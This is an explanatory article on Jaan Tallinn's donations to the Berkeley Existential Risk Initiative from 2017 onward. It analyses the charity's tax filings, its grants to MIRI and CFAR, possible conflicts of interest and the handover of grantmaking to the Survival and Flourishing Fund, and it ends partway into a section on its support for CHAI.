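# Jaan Tallinn's Donations to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2017

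## How BERI was set up and why Tallinn funded it

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that gives free practical help, such as staff, purchases and event planning, to university researchers working on existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The mathematician Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. In December of that year Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had become rich as one of the engineers behind Skype, gave it about $5 million, and he made more gifts later. BERI granted part of the money to other charities, until it handed its grantmaking to a new organization, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in 2019. It used another part to help research groups, first among them the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

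Tallinn had funded work on AI risk for years before he donated to BERI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names him and the investor Peter Thiel as key funders of the few organisations that worked on the dangers of advanced AI before 2012. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. According to Fortune (2020), he also gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and was an early backer of OpenAI.

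Critch came from the same circle. On his website, he lists a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics, co-founding the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on decision-making), work as an algorithmic stock trader, and a research fellowship at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In 2017 he became a research scientist at CHAI, the first group BERI served. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality both received grants from BERI that year. Critch therefore knew first-hand what such groups lacked, but he also had a personal connection to several of the organizations that stood to gain. BERI's bylaws now contain a conflict-of-interest policy, which BERI's *Transparency* page lists among its governing documents.

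### What BERI was for

A university research group can have money and still be unable to spend it quickly. To hire a programmer for three weeks, or someone to run a workshop next month, it has to go through the university's hiring and purchasing offices, which can be slow. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that backed BERI early, had the impression that academic institutions often find this kind of flexible spending difficult. An outside charity can avoid these delays by hiring the people or buying the things the researchers need, so the university doesn't have to process anything.

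In a funding proposal from the first half of 2017, BERI described two cases in which it had already done this. CHAI had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside business hours, when university staff were not available to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator who was. BERI also lent CHAI a contract web developer to work on its website, which a student, Smitha Milli, had built and maintained herself. The developer usually finished a task on the day he received it, and Milli could focus more on research.

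The proposal also argued more generally that being small was an advantage. BERI could try out several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, before committing to one. It could decide on funding fast, and it had few restrictions on what it could pay for. The proposal also argued that academic researchers advance by publishing papers, so they have little reason to clean up software for public release or to rebuild someone else's published result in usable form. A contractor who hopes for a job in industry may be glad to have such work to show. For this reason, the first position on BERI's list for CHAI was a machine learning engineer. An event coordinator, a typesetter, a Python developer and an illustrator were further down. BERI imagined that with more money it could do nearly anything a company does to keep its staff productive, including providing office snacks and ergonomic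 desks.

All this is plausible, but the evidence for it in 2017 was thin, consisting of a few small jobs and praise from two people at CHAI in a fundraising document. BERI acknowledged that it did not yet have a robust track record. It proposed its collaborators' satisfaction as a useful proxy for success, provided one trusted its choice of collaborators. It also planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and the hours its contractors worked, but to share those records confidentially with funders rather than publish them on its website. This has made the results harder for outsiders to judge.

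BERI was tiny. Critch directed it as a volunteer and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it, while a part-time operations manager and a part-time IT consultant did much of the remaining work. For the next year and a half, BERI budgeted $162,490 for its core staff and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI, and it had uses for another $245,810 if it found a donor. The budget had no line for grants to other charities. BERI mentioned "occasionally financial support" for researchers, with examples on the scale of sponsoring a visitor or helping to pay for a workshop.

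### From incorporation to the December gift

BERI incorporated in February 2017. It is a public charity, which in US law means a tax-exempt charity that normally draws its support from a broad range of donors, whereas a private foundation is usually funded by one person, family or company. Like most US charities, BERI must file a Form 990 every year, a public return that lists its income, spending, grants and officers. The public copy normally omits donors' names.

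The first outside money came within weeks. Critch asked for $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects concerned with humanity's long-run prospects. The fund's payout report, *March 2017* (2017), records a grant of $14,838.02 on 21 March, which was all the money the fund had at the time. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund provided the remaining $35,000 or so.

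A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The gift then legally comes from the sponsor, so tax filings name the sponsor rather than the donor. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a page that draws on Form 990 data, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a major sponsor of donor-advised funds, as BERI's largest recorded funder for 2020 to 2024. That listing doesn't show who recommended the gifts. BERI's own donor list may name the donor instead, but only if the donor has agreed.

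The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund gave modest reasons for backing Critch. The manager thought that the basic idea made sense, that a separate charity could help researchers faster than a university could, and that Critch, whom the manager knew, could make it happen. The manager could also review in a year or two how helpful BERI had been. The manager saw the fund as a natural first place for new ventures to ask for money, and so "did not check much" whether someone else would have paid. The grant was small and based on confidence in Critch and the idea. It is little evidence of whether BERI's services were worth their cost, since there were hardly any services to examine at that point.

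The order of events does not support calling Tallinn's gifts BERI's founding donations, as some writers do. When BERI wrote its proposal, it had about $50,000 available: about $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan. (The pledges are close in size to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant and may be the same money.) The proposal did not name BERI's donors, but the sums are too small to include a gift on the scale of Tallinn's later ones. Open Philanthropy's grant followed in July, for core staff and the work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) gives the amount as $403,890, exactly the sum of the two main items in BERI's budget. By the autumn BERI was also attracting experienced people. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, or FHI (2017), wrote in its report on the third quarter that Kyle Scott was leaving for BERI. He was one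 of two departing staff members FHI called core to its operations.

What happened in the autumn is less clear. On 25 September BERI announced a programme of grants to other organisations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled largely from BERI's own blog posts, lists about $270,000 in such grants by the end of November. It doesn't record Tallinn's gift, which went to the grants programme, until December. BERI also received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each that month, from an anonymous donor and the Casey and Family Foundation.

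Tallinn probably gave BERI money, or firmly promised it, before December 2017, though his December gift is the first that can be dated. BERI's $50,000 could not have covered the grants it made before then, and Open Philanthropy had given its money for other purposes, so some donor must have given or promised a good deal more by September. Tallinn is the obvious candidate because his December gift went to the same programme, and the wiki's AI safety timeline lists him as a funder of the programme in its summary of 2017. The first two grants also went to the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, and to MIRI, which he had supported. This is weak evidence, since both were prominent in a small field and Critch had just come from one of them. The timeline's summary does not date Tallinn's first gift, and Rice's chronology of BERI does not name a donor for the September grants.

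Tallinn was not a founder of BERI. By December the charity had existed for ten months and had staff, a first collaborator and money from other donors. But his gift did change BERI, which had planned to lend researchers a web developer and now had millions of dollars to give away.

### Why Tallinn gave

In a public conversation in San Francisco in 2018, with Critch in the audience, Tallinn said he had been working with BERI to see how they could "institutionalize" him. He explained that Critch had originally conceived BERI to help institutions that work on existential risk. Tallinn then asked BERI whether it could help him too, and Critch decided that Tallinn was himself something like an institution. This was a joke, but an accurate description of the arrangement. By his own count, Tallinn had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over about ten years, and he now wanted to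 give much more, so he needed people to look into applicants and handle the payments.

Tallinn's worry about AI went back to essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system able to improve its own design might do so repeatedly until nobody could switch it off. Tallinn said he checked such arguments for bugs, as a programmer checks code, and gave an argument some probability if he found none. By 2018 he also took other scenarios seriously. In one, AI systems never learn to understand and improve themselves but still become better planners than people, and the world grows unstable because humans are no longer in charge.

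Tallinn had a separate reason for giving more, and soon, which he offered half in jest. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI. If so, money would become meaningless, and it made no sense to have the largest possible fortune when that happened. What mattered was how much time he had left to spend it. For this reason, he had begun to increase his giving in 2017, the year of the December gift. He admitted that he might be wrong and that something like the present economy might continue.

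The argument gives a reason to spend early, but not a way to choose projects, and an early gift to a project that achieves nothing is still wasted. In choosing projects, Tallinn wanted variety in the field. When capable people who shared his concern wanted to contribute, he gave them a little money at first, and more if they stayed and became productive. BERI's history in 2017 doesn't follow that pattern closely, at least in the dated record, which begins with a gift of about $5 million to a charity less than a year old. The difference may be that most of this money was meant for other organisations, so Tallinn was trusting BERI to pass funds on rather than betting the whole sum on its own work.

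He said he preferred nonprofits "almost entirely". Drawing on computer science, he argued that a system optimising for two targets at once will not do best on either, so an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world must trade one against the other. He compared AI companies to a start-up that proposed to do fundamental physics and then turn the results into a commercial advantage. The preference applied more to his gifts than to his investments. In the same conversation he mentioned a stake in Nectome, a brain-preservation company, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic.

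When asked where other donors should give, Tallinn named BERI, because he could not easily give it more himself. He said his share of its funding would become too large and that it would help if other people joined him. He did not say whether he had a legal limit in mind or was just being prudent, but there is a possible reason in US law. To remain a public charity, an organisation usually has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and only a small part of a very large gift from one individual counts towards that third. A charity that depends on a single rich donor can therefore lose its public charity status, although a new one has its first five years to build a broader base.

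A charity can also count as public if it is a supporting organisation, which exists to support another public charity. It does not have to pass the same test of broad support, but the law forbids its large donors to control it. In January 2018, a month after Tallinn's gift, BERI's leaders incorporated a separate charity, the BERI Support Fund, to make grants in support of BERI's mission. Rice's chronology lists the fund's purpose as more oversight of grant-making, followed by "how?" in brackets.

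## What the tax filings show about the money

BERI's Form 990 returns are the best evidence of how much it received and spent. Outside accountants also examined most of the accounts behind them. BERI lists audited statements for 2017 and 2020 to 2023, only a review for 2019, and nothing for 2018. In a review, accountants ask questions and look for anomalies but don't test the records. The figures below come from BERI's returns, which are available for every year to 2024 on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings. Net assets are what BERI owned minus what it owed at the end of December.

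| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8,278,780 | $668,662 | $7,610,118 |
| 2018 | $1,668,068 | $3,839,522 | $5,438,664 |
| 2019 | $860,570 | $3,505,219 | $2,857,038 |
| 2020 | $1,951,993 | $2,804,516 | $2,004,515 |
| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $2,449,349 | $2,372,706 |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $3,434,694 | $5,800,258 |
| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $6,952,488 | $6,116,622 |
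| 2024 | $5,758,271 | $7,565,461 | $4,309,432 |

BERI ended its first year with more than eleven times what it had spent that year. It then ran the reserve down. From 2018 to 2020 it took in $4,480,631 and spent $10,149,257, so $5,668,626 had to come out of savings. (The year-end figures fell by about $63,000 less than that, because of an adjustment in 2019.)

BERI had spent most of the 2017 money by the end of 2020, though the exact share depends on which gifts it spent first. If it spent its oldest money first, the 2017 reserve ran out early in 2020, since spending in 2018 and 2019 came to $7.34 million. If it spent each year's new gifts first, about three-quarters of the reserve was gone by the end of 2020. The actual figure is probably between the two, because donors had restricted some gifts to particular purposes. About $2 million of the 2017 money went to start the Survival and Flourishing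 Fund (SFF).

BERI's revenue jumped starting in 2022, but much of the later money was for MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, rather than for BERI's university work. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was the programme's fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing its money under BERI's own charitable status, until MATS incorporated independently. On its 2023 return, BERI reported spending $3,722,621 on MATS, more than half of its total spending for the year. Donors had also restricted $3.4 million of the $4.3 million BERI still held in reserve, according to Siviq's copy of the 2024 return.

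### How much came from Tallinn

The public copies of the returns show "RESTRICTED" in place of each large donor's name, address and amount. Estimating Tallinn's share therefore requires comparing the totals with what BERI disclosed elsewhere.

Two disclosures are useful. Timelines Wiki lists a gift of about $5 million in December 2017, which it took from BERI's update for that month. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on BERI gives running totals, which put Tallinn's gifts at more than $7 million as of July 2022. The user who edited the page that month, sawyer (2022), is presumably Sawyer Bernath, who was running BERI at the time and would have had access to its books.

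The second disclosure also lists more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $1.6 million from SFF, $100,000 from the Future Fund and about $5 million from everyone else. All the amounts in the disclosure add up to roughly $17 million. That total is plausible for mid-2022, since BERI's returns show total revenue of $15.6 million by the end of 2021 and $22.4 million by the end of 2022.

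For 2017, the known gifts can be subtracted from the total:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2017 | $8,278,780 |
| Tallinn, December | about $5,000,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, July | $403,890 |
| Anonymous donor and the Casey and Family Foundation, December | $200,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and others, spring | about $50,000 |
| Remainder | about $2,625,000 |

Some of this remainder was not gifts. Charities report the gifts they received over the past five years on Schedule A, an attachment to the Form 990, and BERI's 2021 return lists $7,552,565 for 2017. That is about $726,000 less than its revenue for that year. The difference may be profit from selling donated property for more than its recorded value, since Schedule A leaves out profits on asset sales, but the 2017 totals don't identify the income. The gap was larger in 2018, at about $969,000. Excluding the $726,000, about $1.9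 million of the 2017 gifts have no known donor.

Tallinn could well have given most of that $1.9 million. His disclosed total of more than $7 million exceeds the December gift by at least about $2 million, and BERI's grants that autumn suggest that he had given or promised money before December. He could also have given the extra $2 million later, but not all of it in 2018 and 2019, because BERI received only $1.56 million in gifts from all donors in those two years. At least some of it must therefore have come earlier in 2017 or after 2019.

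Schedule A also shows the most that any one private donor could have given. To show that it has broad support, a public charity adds up five years of income and counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total. It reports everything above that limit as a single sum. For 2017 to 2021, BERI's total was $13,860,694, so the limit was $277,214, and the sum above the limit was $8,546,404. If only one donor exceeded the limit, that donor gave the sum of those last two amounts, $8,823,618. If several did, each gave less. Tallinn's disclosed total does not exceed this maximum.

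The ceiling falls sharply, to $2.83 million, for 2019 to 2023, a five-year window that excludes 2017 and 2018. The very large private gifts to BERI therefore came in its first two years. However, the calculation may entirely miss a rich donor who gives through a donor-advised fund, because the sponsors of these funds are public charities, and a charity can usually count money from another public charity in full.

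### The BERI Support Fund

The charity that BERI's leaders incorporated in January 2018 briefly held a large sum. Siviq's copy of its first return shows a single large gift that year, described only as "in-kind property" and valued at $1,532,801. The charity sold the property before the end of the year for $1,513,378, a loss of $19,423. Its directors had begun looking into possible grants but had not finished, and it made none in 2018. Its only expense was $3,984 for the office.

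In 2019 the fund took in another $340,849 and spent about $1.1 million, which left it with $749,676. By the start of 2021 it had only $16,680. Siviq lists no return for 2020, so it isn't clear where the other $733,000 went, though BERI is one possible recipient. The fund paid its last $16,680 to BERI on 28 December 2021 and dissolved, and BERI reported the same amount as income from a related organisation.

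The return for 2018 omits the donor's name and any further description of the property, so the $1.5 million can't be counted toward any named person's total.

BERI created the fund to add oversight, and it did add some. The fund had its own board, and its directors had to disclose financial interests and family ties that could create conflicts. The arrangement also made the grants somewhat independent of large donors. The fund was a supporting organisation, which large donors may not control, and its stated purpose allowed it to support only organisations that its donors did not control. The grants were much less independent of BERI. Critch was president of both organisations, and BERI paid the fund's treasurer and did most of the administrative work. BERI could also appoint most of the fund's directors, because the fund was a "Type I" supporting organisation.

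A second possible reason, which BERI did not state, is that a large gift to the Support Fund stayed out of BERI's own calculation of public support. The law requires a public charity to get at least a third of its support from sources that count as public, and BERI's share for 2017 to 2021 was 38%. If the Support Fund's income of about $1.85 million in 2018 and 2019 had gone to BERI instead, from a donor already over the limit, the share would have been about 34%. BERI was still within the five-year grace period for new charities, and by the time it had to meet the test, the 2017 gifts no longer counted in the calculation and the share was 83%. BERI therefore didn't need the fund to protect its status, but nobody could have been sure of that in January 2018.

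### Gifts through donor-advised funds

From 2020 to 2024, most of the money donated to BERI came from organisations that hold money for other donors. Grantable lists four of them: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with $12.9 million, Founders Pledge with $3.2 million, National Philanthropic Trust with $2.0 million and Vanguard Charitable with $0.8 million. Together they gave about four-fifths of the $23.3 million in contributions that BERI reported for those years.

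SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the largest of these payers, but that isn't enough to attribute the foundation's payments to Tallinn. The foundation serves many donors, and it gives the purpose of every payment to BERI as "Public Safety". Its 2020 payment of $750,200 may include $150,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for BERI that January. Grantable shows no 2020 payment from Good Ventures, the foundation that publishes the grant, and no other payer listed for that year gave enough to include it. However, the payments Grantable lists for 2020 cover only about $778,000 of the $1.95 million BERI received, so the grant may be among the payments it doesn't list.

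Payments from Founders Pledge are easier to trace because it describes their purposes, which can be compared with the grant recommendations that SFF makes to donors and publishes. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* records that in the first half of 2021 SFF recommended a grant of $333,000 from Tallinn to BERI for its work with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Founders Pledge paid BERI $1,596,000 that year for six purposes, one of which was the Stanford group. Because the year, recipient and purpose all match, Tallinn's $333,000 was very likely part of that payment. The amount can't be checked because Founders Pledge reported one sum for all six purposes, and the match doesn't establish who gave the other $1,263,000.

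Some recommendations could match more than one payment in the tax filings. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that SFF had given BERI $247,000 for BERI's work with CHAI. Founders Pledge paid BERI only $20,000 that year, for a different project at Cambridge. The $247,000 may have come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2020, or it may be part of the 2021 Founders Pledge payment, which also covered the work with CHAI. The announcement names SFF as the donor, but SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, so the money could have come from Tallinn or someone else.

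On Schedule A of its 2024 return, BERI reported $2,674,061 in contributions above the 2% limit of $491,939 for the previous five years. If only one donor exceeded the limit, that donor gave $3,166,000, which is exactly the total of the Founders Pledge payments from 2021 to 2024. BERI's accountants therefore seem to have treated those payments as coming from one large donor. The same calculation for the 2023 return gives $2,832,406, which is close to, but doesn't match, the $2,795,000 in payments from 2021 to 2023. The accountants may have known of one person behind the payments, or they may simply have entered Founders Pledge as the donor.

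BERI's July 2022 totals also fit this reading. They list more than $1.6 million under SFF, and Founders Pledge had paid BERI $1,616,000 by the end of 2021. If that is the same money, BERI counted it under SFF rather than Tallinn, even though at least some of it was his. The figure of more than $7 million would then understate what he gave, and his total by mid-2022 could be above $8.6 million.

However, adding the SFF money to Tallinn's total risks double counting. SFF started with about $2 million that Tallinn had already given to BERI. If any of that came back to BERI on SFF's recommendation, the same money appears twice in BERI's revenue.

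## Grants to other organisations and the handover to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

BERI announced its grants programme in September 2017 and named the first two recipients the same day, so it had chosen them before anyone could respond to the announcement. The table lists dated grants to organisations up to 2022. The entries up to March 2018 come from Timelines Wiki, and those for 2021 and 2022 from BERI's tax returns.

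| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | None listed |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | None listed |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | None listed |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
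| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | None listed |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | Permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |
| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | about $2,000,000 | Starting the fund |
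| 2021 | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs | $531,227 | "Survival and Flourishing" |
| 2022 | CFAR | $70,125 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| 2022 | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs | $20,996 | "Survival and Flourishing" |

The grants dated 2017 add up to $470,000. By the end of March 2018 the total was $1,375,000.

The recipients' records show that this list is incomplete. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists BERI among its donors of at least $500,000. The two dated grants total $200,000, so BERI must have given MIRI at least $300,000 more. CFAR reports in an overview of its 2018 and 2019 finances that half of its 2018 income of about $2.2 million was general support from BERI. Of that roughly $1.1 million, $800,000 was for the venue. The other $300,000 can't be the LessWrong grant, because CFAR excludes LessWrong's money from these figures. CFAR may have counted the December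 2017 grant as 2018 income, but that still leaves about $200,000 that isn't in the table.

Two websites that compile Form 990 data give a rough idea of the later grants. Intellispect lists 18 grants from 2018 to 2022, worth $5,923,837. Impala puts BERI's total payments to CFAR at $1.7 million and its total payments to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where SFF keeps its donor-advised fund, at $2.5 million. The CFAR total exceeds the grants already described by about $300,000 to $450,000, most of which BERI probably paid in 2019, when CFAR again listed it among its main funders. Subtracting the grants to CFAR, the community foundation and Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs from the 2018 to 2022 total leaves about $1.3 million for MIRI and all other recipients.

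BERI has made grants since then, but they have little to do with the programme Tallinn funded. Cause IQ lists two in 2023, for $40,380 and $26,000. In 2024 BERI made five sub-grants totalling about $2.06 million. According to Siviq, $1,521,400 of that went to MATS, the training programme whose money BERI had been managing.

### The CFAR venue and LessWrong 2.0

The venue grant was by far the largest of the early grants. CFAR used it for the down payment on a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the California coast north of San Francisco. Buying and renovating the property took about 40% of the $2.6 million CFAR spent in 2018, or a little over $1 million, so BERI covered roughly three-quarters of the property's cost that year. According to CFAR's *Venue*, the property has about 5,500 square feet, with 12 bedrooms, 50 beds and a classroom for 40 people, and other groups can hire it.

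CFAR therefore bought what the grant was meant to buy. Whether this was a good use of $800,000 depends on how often CFAR and its tenants used the house, and what they would have paid to rent somewhere else. The purchase didn't make CFAR financially secure. By December 2019 CFAR had enough money for about a year, less than the year and a half it aimed for. Open Philanthropy, which had been giving it about $500,000 a year, had decided to end its general support with a final partial grant. CFAR was looking for new funders to avoid "major cutbacks", and it planned to ask SFF for $225,000 a year. Tallinn seems to have become less interested in CFAR later, since SFF's main round in 2026 recommended only $5,000 from him for it.

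LessWrong 2.0 was a rebuilt version of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had started. It was legally part of CFAR but raised and managed its own money. The new site lasted, and its team grew. According to *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, the team became part of Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs Lighthaven, an events campus in Berkeley. By 2026 Lightcone was a charity in its own right, and SFF recommended about $3.2 million for it, nearly all from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. BERI gave its $100,000 early, when a new project most needs money, but CFAR's accounts exclude LessWrong, so they don't show what share of the rebuilding the grant paid for.

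BERI's last grant to CFAR, $70,125 in 2022, was also for Lightcone. The money was probably left over from the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, which BERI had announced in April 2018 with Anna Salamon of CFAR managing it as a volunteer. The announcement contained no specific plans, and the initiative achieved little. In 2022 BERI reported that it had given the initiative's leftover money to another organisation for a similar programme. It made only two grants to US organisations that year, and the Lightcone grant fits this description much better than the other one.

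### Grants to individuals

In 2018 BERI also opened a grant competition for individuals. It wanted to fund people who needed less supervision than a contractor, on any project they could connect to humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. These grants carried a new kind of risk for BERI because each depended almost entirely on one person, unlike a grant to an institution such as MIRI, which had a staff and a track record.

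BERI invited applications from people in any country who had working English and could keep their total workload, including other jobs, to 50 hours a week. It capped funding for full-time work at $300,000 per person a year, of which at most $150,000 could be salary, and reduced both limits in proportion for part-time work. Applicants needed their employer's written agreement if the grant would cut into an existing job. Recipients had to finish the project or explain what had gone wrong, and BERI could ask for the money back if it saw neither a strong effort nor a useful lesson.

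One reader objected to this last rule, arguing that much of a grant's value lay in the financial security it gave, which people would lose if they feared having to repay the money a year later. BERI replied that repayment was unlikely, that it expected several projects to fail, and that it could agree on regular check-ins with anyone who was nervous. According to its 2021 return, BERI recovered $21,056 from earlier years' grants, though not necessarily under this rule.

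An anonymous committee of at least three people was to rank the applications and fund the best ones within a budget of $750,000. Each member needed at least a year's experience in research or management at an institution working on humanity's survival. At least 21% of the committee had to come from outside BERI.

Grantable's *Project Grants Program* lists 18 grants from 55 applications. They ranged from $1,900 to $150,000 and totalled $799,465, slightly over budget. Three committee members read the applications, contacted references and consulted advisers. They considered applicants' past work and commitment, the project's likely impact, possible harms and cost-effectiveness, and what would happen without BERI's money. They then sent their recommendations to BERI's "First Grant Fund Committee" and BERI's board for approval. Projects included research on AI safety and policy, a platform for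 predictions about existential risk, and "circling", a kind of guided group conversation, for people who work on such risks.

The committee spent about 77 hours on the applications, or 1.4 hours each, including time spent on references. That isn't much for grants averaging $44,000. It might have been enough for applicants whom the committee already knew or whose work was easy to judge. But such short reviews would favour people already inside a small community, and outsiders can't check how much they did because BERI kept the committee members' names secret.

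Tallinn paid for at least some of the individual grants made in 2018. BERI later wrote that it had sought his money for a competition in "Fall 2018", but applications for the first round closed on 30 June, and BERI was due to notify the winners by the end of August. BERI may have meant a second competition, or the time when it paid the first winners. There is decent but inconclusive evidence that Tallinn funded the first round too. BERI had few other sources of money on that scale, and a committee responsible for one of its grant funds had to approve the awards.

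BERI was still administering three of the 2018 grants in 2021 and finished the last of them in 2022.

### Who decided, and the question of conflicts

BERI disclosed more about how it chose individuals than about how it chose organisations, although organisations received several times as much money. In 2019 BERI described Critch as "instrumental" in making the grants from Tallinn's donations. Siviq's *Andrew Critch* lists him as BERI's unpaid executive director and board chair in 2018 and 2019, working about eight hours a week. In those years he was also advising Tallinn personally and was president, then chair, of the BERI Support Fund, the separate charity that was supposed to add oversight.

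MIRI, where Critch had worked, and CFAR, which he had co-founded, received $1.2 million (87%) of the $1,375,000 in dated grants up to March 2018. Another $150,000 went to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. The remaining $25,000, in two conference grants, went to an organisation without an obvious tie to either man.

This raises a concern about Critch's judgement, but it doesn't mean that he or Tallinn profited. The money went to charities, and Critch took no salary from BERI. Few organisations worked on existential risk in 2017, and anyone who knew them well enough to choose among them had probably worked at one. Open Philanthropy was also funding CFAR at the time, so Critch was not alone in thinking it deserved support. Still, people tend to overrate organisations they helped build, and a founder is badly placed to notice that someone else would have spent $800,000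 better. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse grants could have reduced that risk.

On 19 October 2017, less than a month after the first grants, Critch published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and oversight. It referred to two earlier essays from his personal blog on what he called "deserving trust". The first uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very good predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller sum alone. People the predictor can count on to leave the smaller sum do better, even though they could take both when the time comes to choose. The second essay makes the point less mathematically and distinguishes deserving trust from having a good reputation. Critch wrote that he wanted to know, for himself, that his work deserved the trust society had implicitly placed in it.

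This is a demanding standard, but outsiders can't check whether someone meets it. A donor can't tell from the essays whether Critch would have stepped aside when BERI considered a grant to CFAR.

BERI's written policies are easier to check, but they deal with a narrower problem. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy in its bylaws and a code of conduct for employees and contractors. Its 2021 return, on Siviq, quotes part of the conflict-of-interest policy, which requires every director, principal officer and member of a committee with board powers to sign a statement each year confirming that they have received, read and understood the policy and agree to follow it. BERI held signed statements from all its board members for the previous 12 months. The quoted wording matches a model policy that the US tax authority publishes for charities, which mainly covers financial interests, such as an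 officer owning part of a company the charity pays. An unpaid co-founder's loyalty to another charity could easily fall outside it.

At the end of 2021 BERI's board consisted of Critch, Bernath and the treasurer, Jess Riedel. BERI reported that two of its three voting members were independent. These must have been Riedel and Critch, because Bernath was BERI's paid executive director. On the tax form, independence mainly means that a director has no pay from the charity and no business dealings with it, so a director with close ties to a grant recipient can still count as independent. The form doesn't require charities to report how directors voted or whether any of them recused themselves, so it can't show whether Critch took part in the decisions on MIRI and CFAR.

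### The handover

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would stop making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations and that one or more separate teams would take over. Griffes (2019) reposted the core of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 August, in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Critch would oversee the handover and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers. BERI would continue to make grants to individuals connected with its university collaborations, but it hadn't decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition.

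The passage that Griffes quoted gives no reason for the change. Whether or not BERI intended it, the handover meant that BERI could apply for Tallinn's money alongside other charities without also running the process that awarded it. BERI did apply, and SFF later recommended grants for its university work. The handover also freed BERI to concentrate on its original work from before the large gifts.

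The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it began in 2019, when it received roughly $2 million of Tallinn's money from BERI's programme for organisations. Impala's total of $2.5 million for the community foundation is about $500,000 higher, so BERI may have made a second payment. BERI paid out about $1.56 million in grants of all kinds in 2020, after the announcement, which is enough to include a payment of that size.

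SFF was legally separate from BERI, but at first two people who had overseen BERI's grants also recommended SFF's. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support while remaining head of BERI's board. SFF's other early adviser was Eric Rogstad, a software engineer who was BERI's treasurer until 2021. CFAR received money from both BERI and SFF in 2019.

BERI's grant of $531,227 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs in 2021 almost certainly belongs to the same story, though it isn't the $2 million that started SFF. The recipient is a Californian charity that acts as a legal home for other people's projects. BERI gave the purpose as "Survival and Flourishing" and described the grant as money for regranting to reduce existential risk. The year after, BERI closed its grants programme and reported giving what remained to another organisation for a similar one. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs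 received $20,996 that year, again for "Survival and Flourishing". (This is within $60 of the amount BERI had recovered from old grants in 2021, so it may be mostly the same money.)

BERI probably used a second organisation because SFF could at first give only to charities, not to individuals. A project inside Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs could have taken over the part of BERI's programme that SFF couldn't. The returns don't identify the final recipients or show that all the money came from Tallinn, although he had funded the programme it came from.

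SFF began by recommending grants from its donor-advised fund. It still has that fund, but it soon became mainly a "virtual fund" that collects applications and has them evaluated, while donors decide what to pay for. The assessors are independent, change regularly, and follow a method called the S-Process, which Critch helped develop. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the assessors and the donor each estimate numerically how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and that the recommended amounts come from those estimates. Tallinn, the donor in that round, then had to finalise the grants, and some could fall through if this proved too difficult or slow.

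In 2017 Tallinn gave BERI millions of dollars before it had chosen most of the recipients, whereas the S-Process lets him keep his money until the assessors have made their recommendations. The new arrangement depends less on Critch's judgement, because more people assess each application and they don't stay in the role permanently. It also gives Tallinn more control, since his published priorities guide the assessors and his estimates are used in the calculation. SFF expected its main round in 2026 to distribute $63.64 million, about 32 times the sum it had started with.

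## Support for CHAI and other university groups, and its results

BERI's work for CHAI began with the small jobs it described in its 2017 proposal. When Smitha Milli or anyone else at CHAI wanted a change to the website, they emailed BERI's web developer, who made it with almost no oversight.

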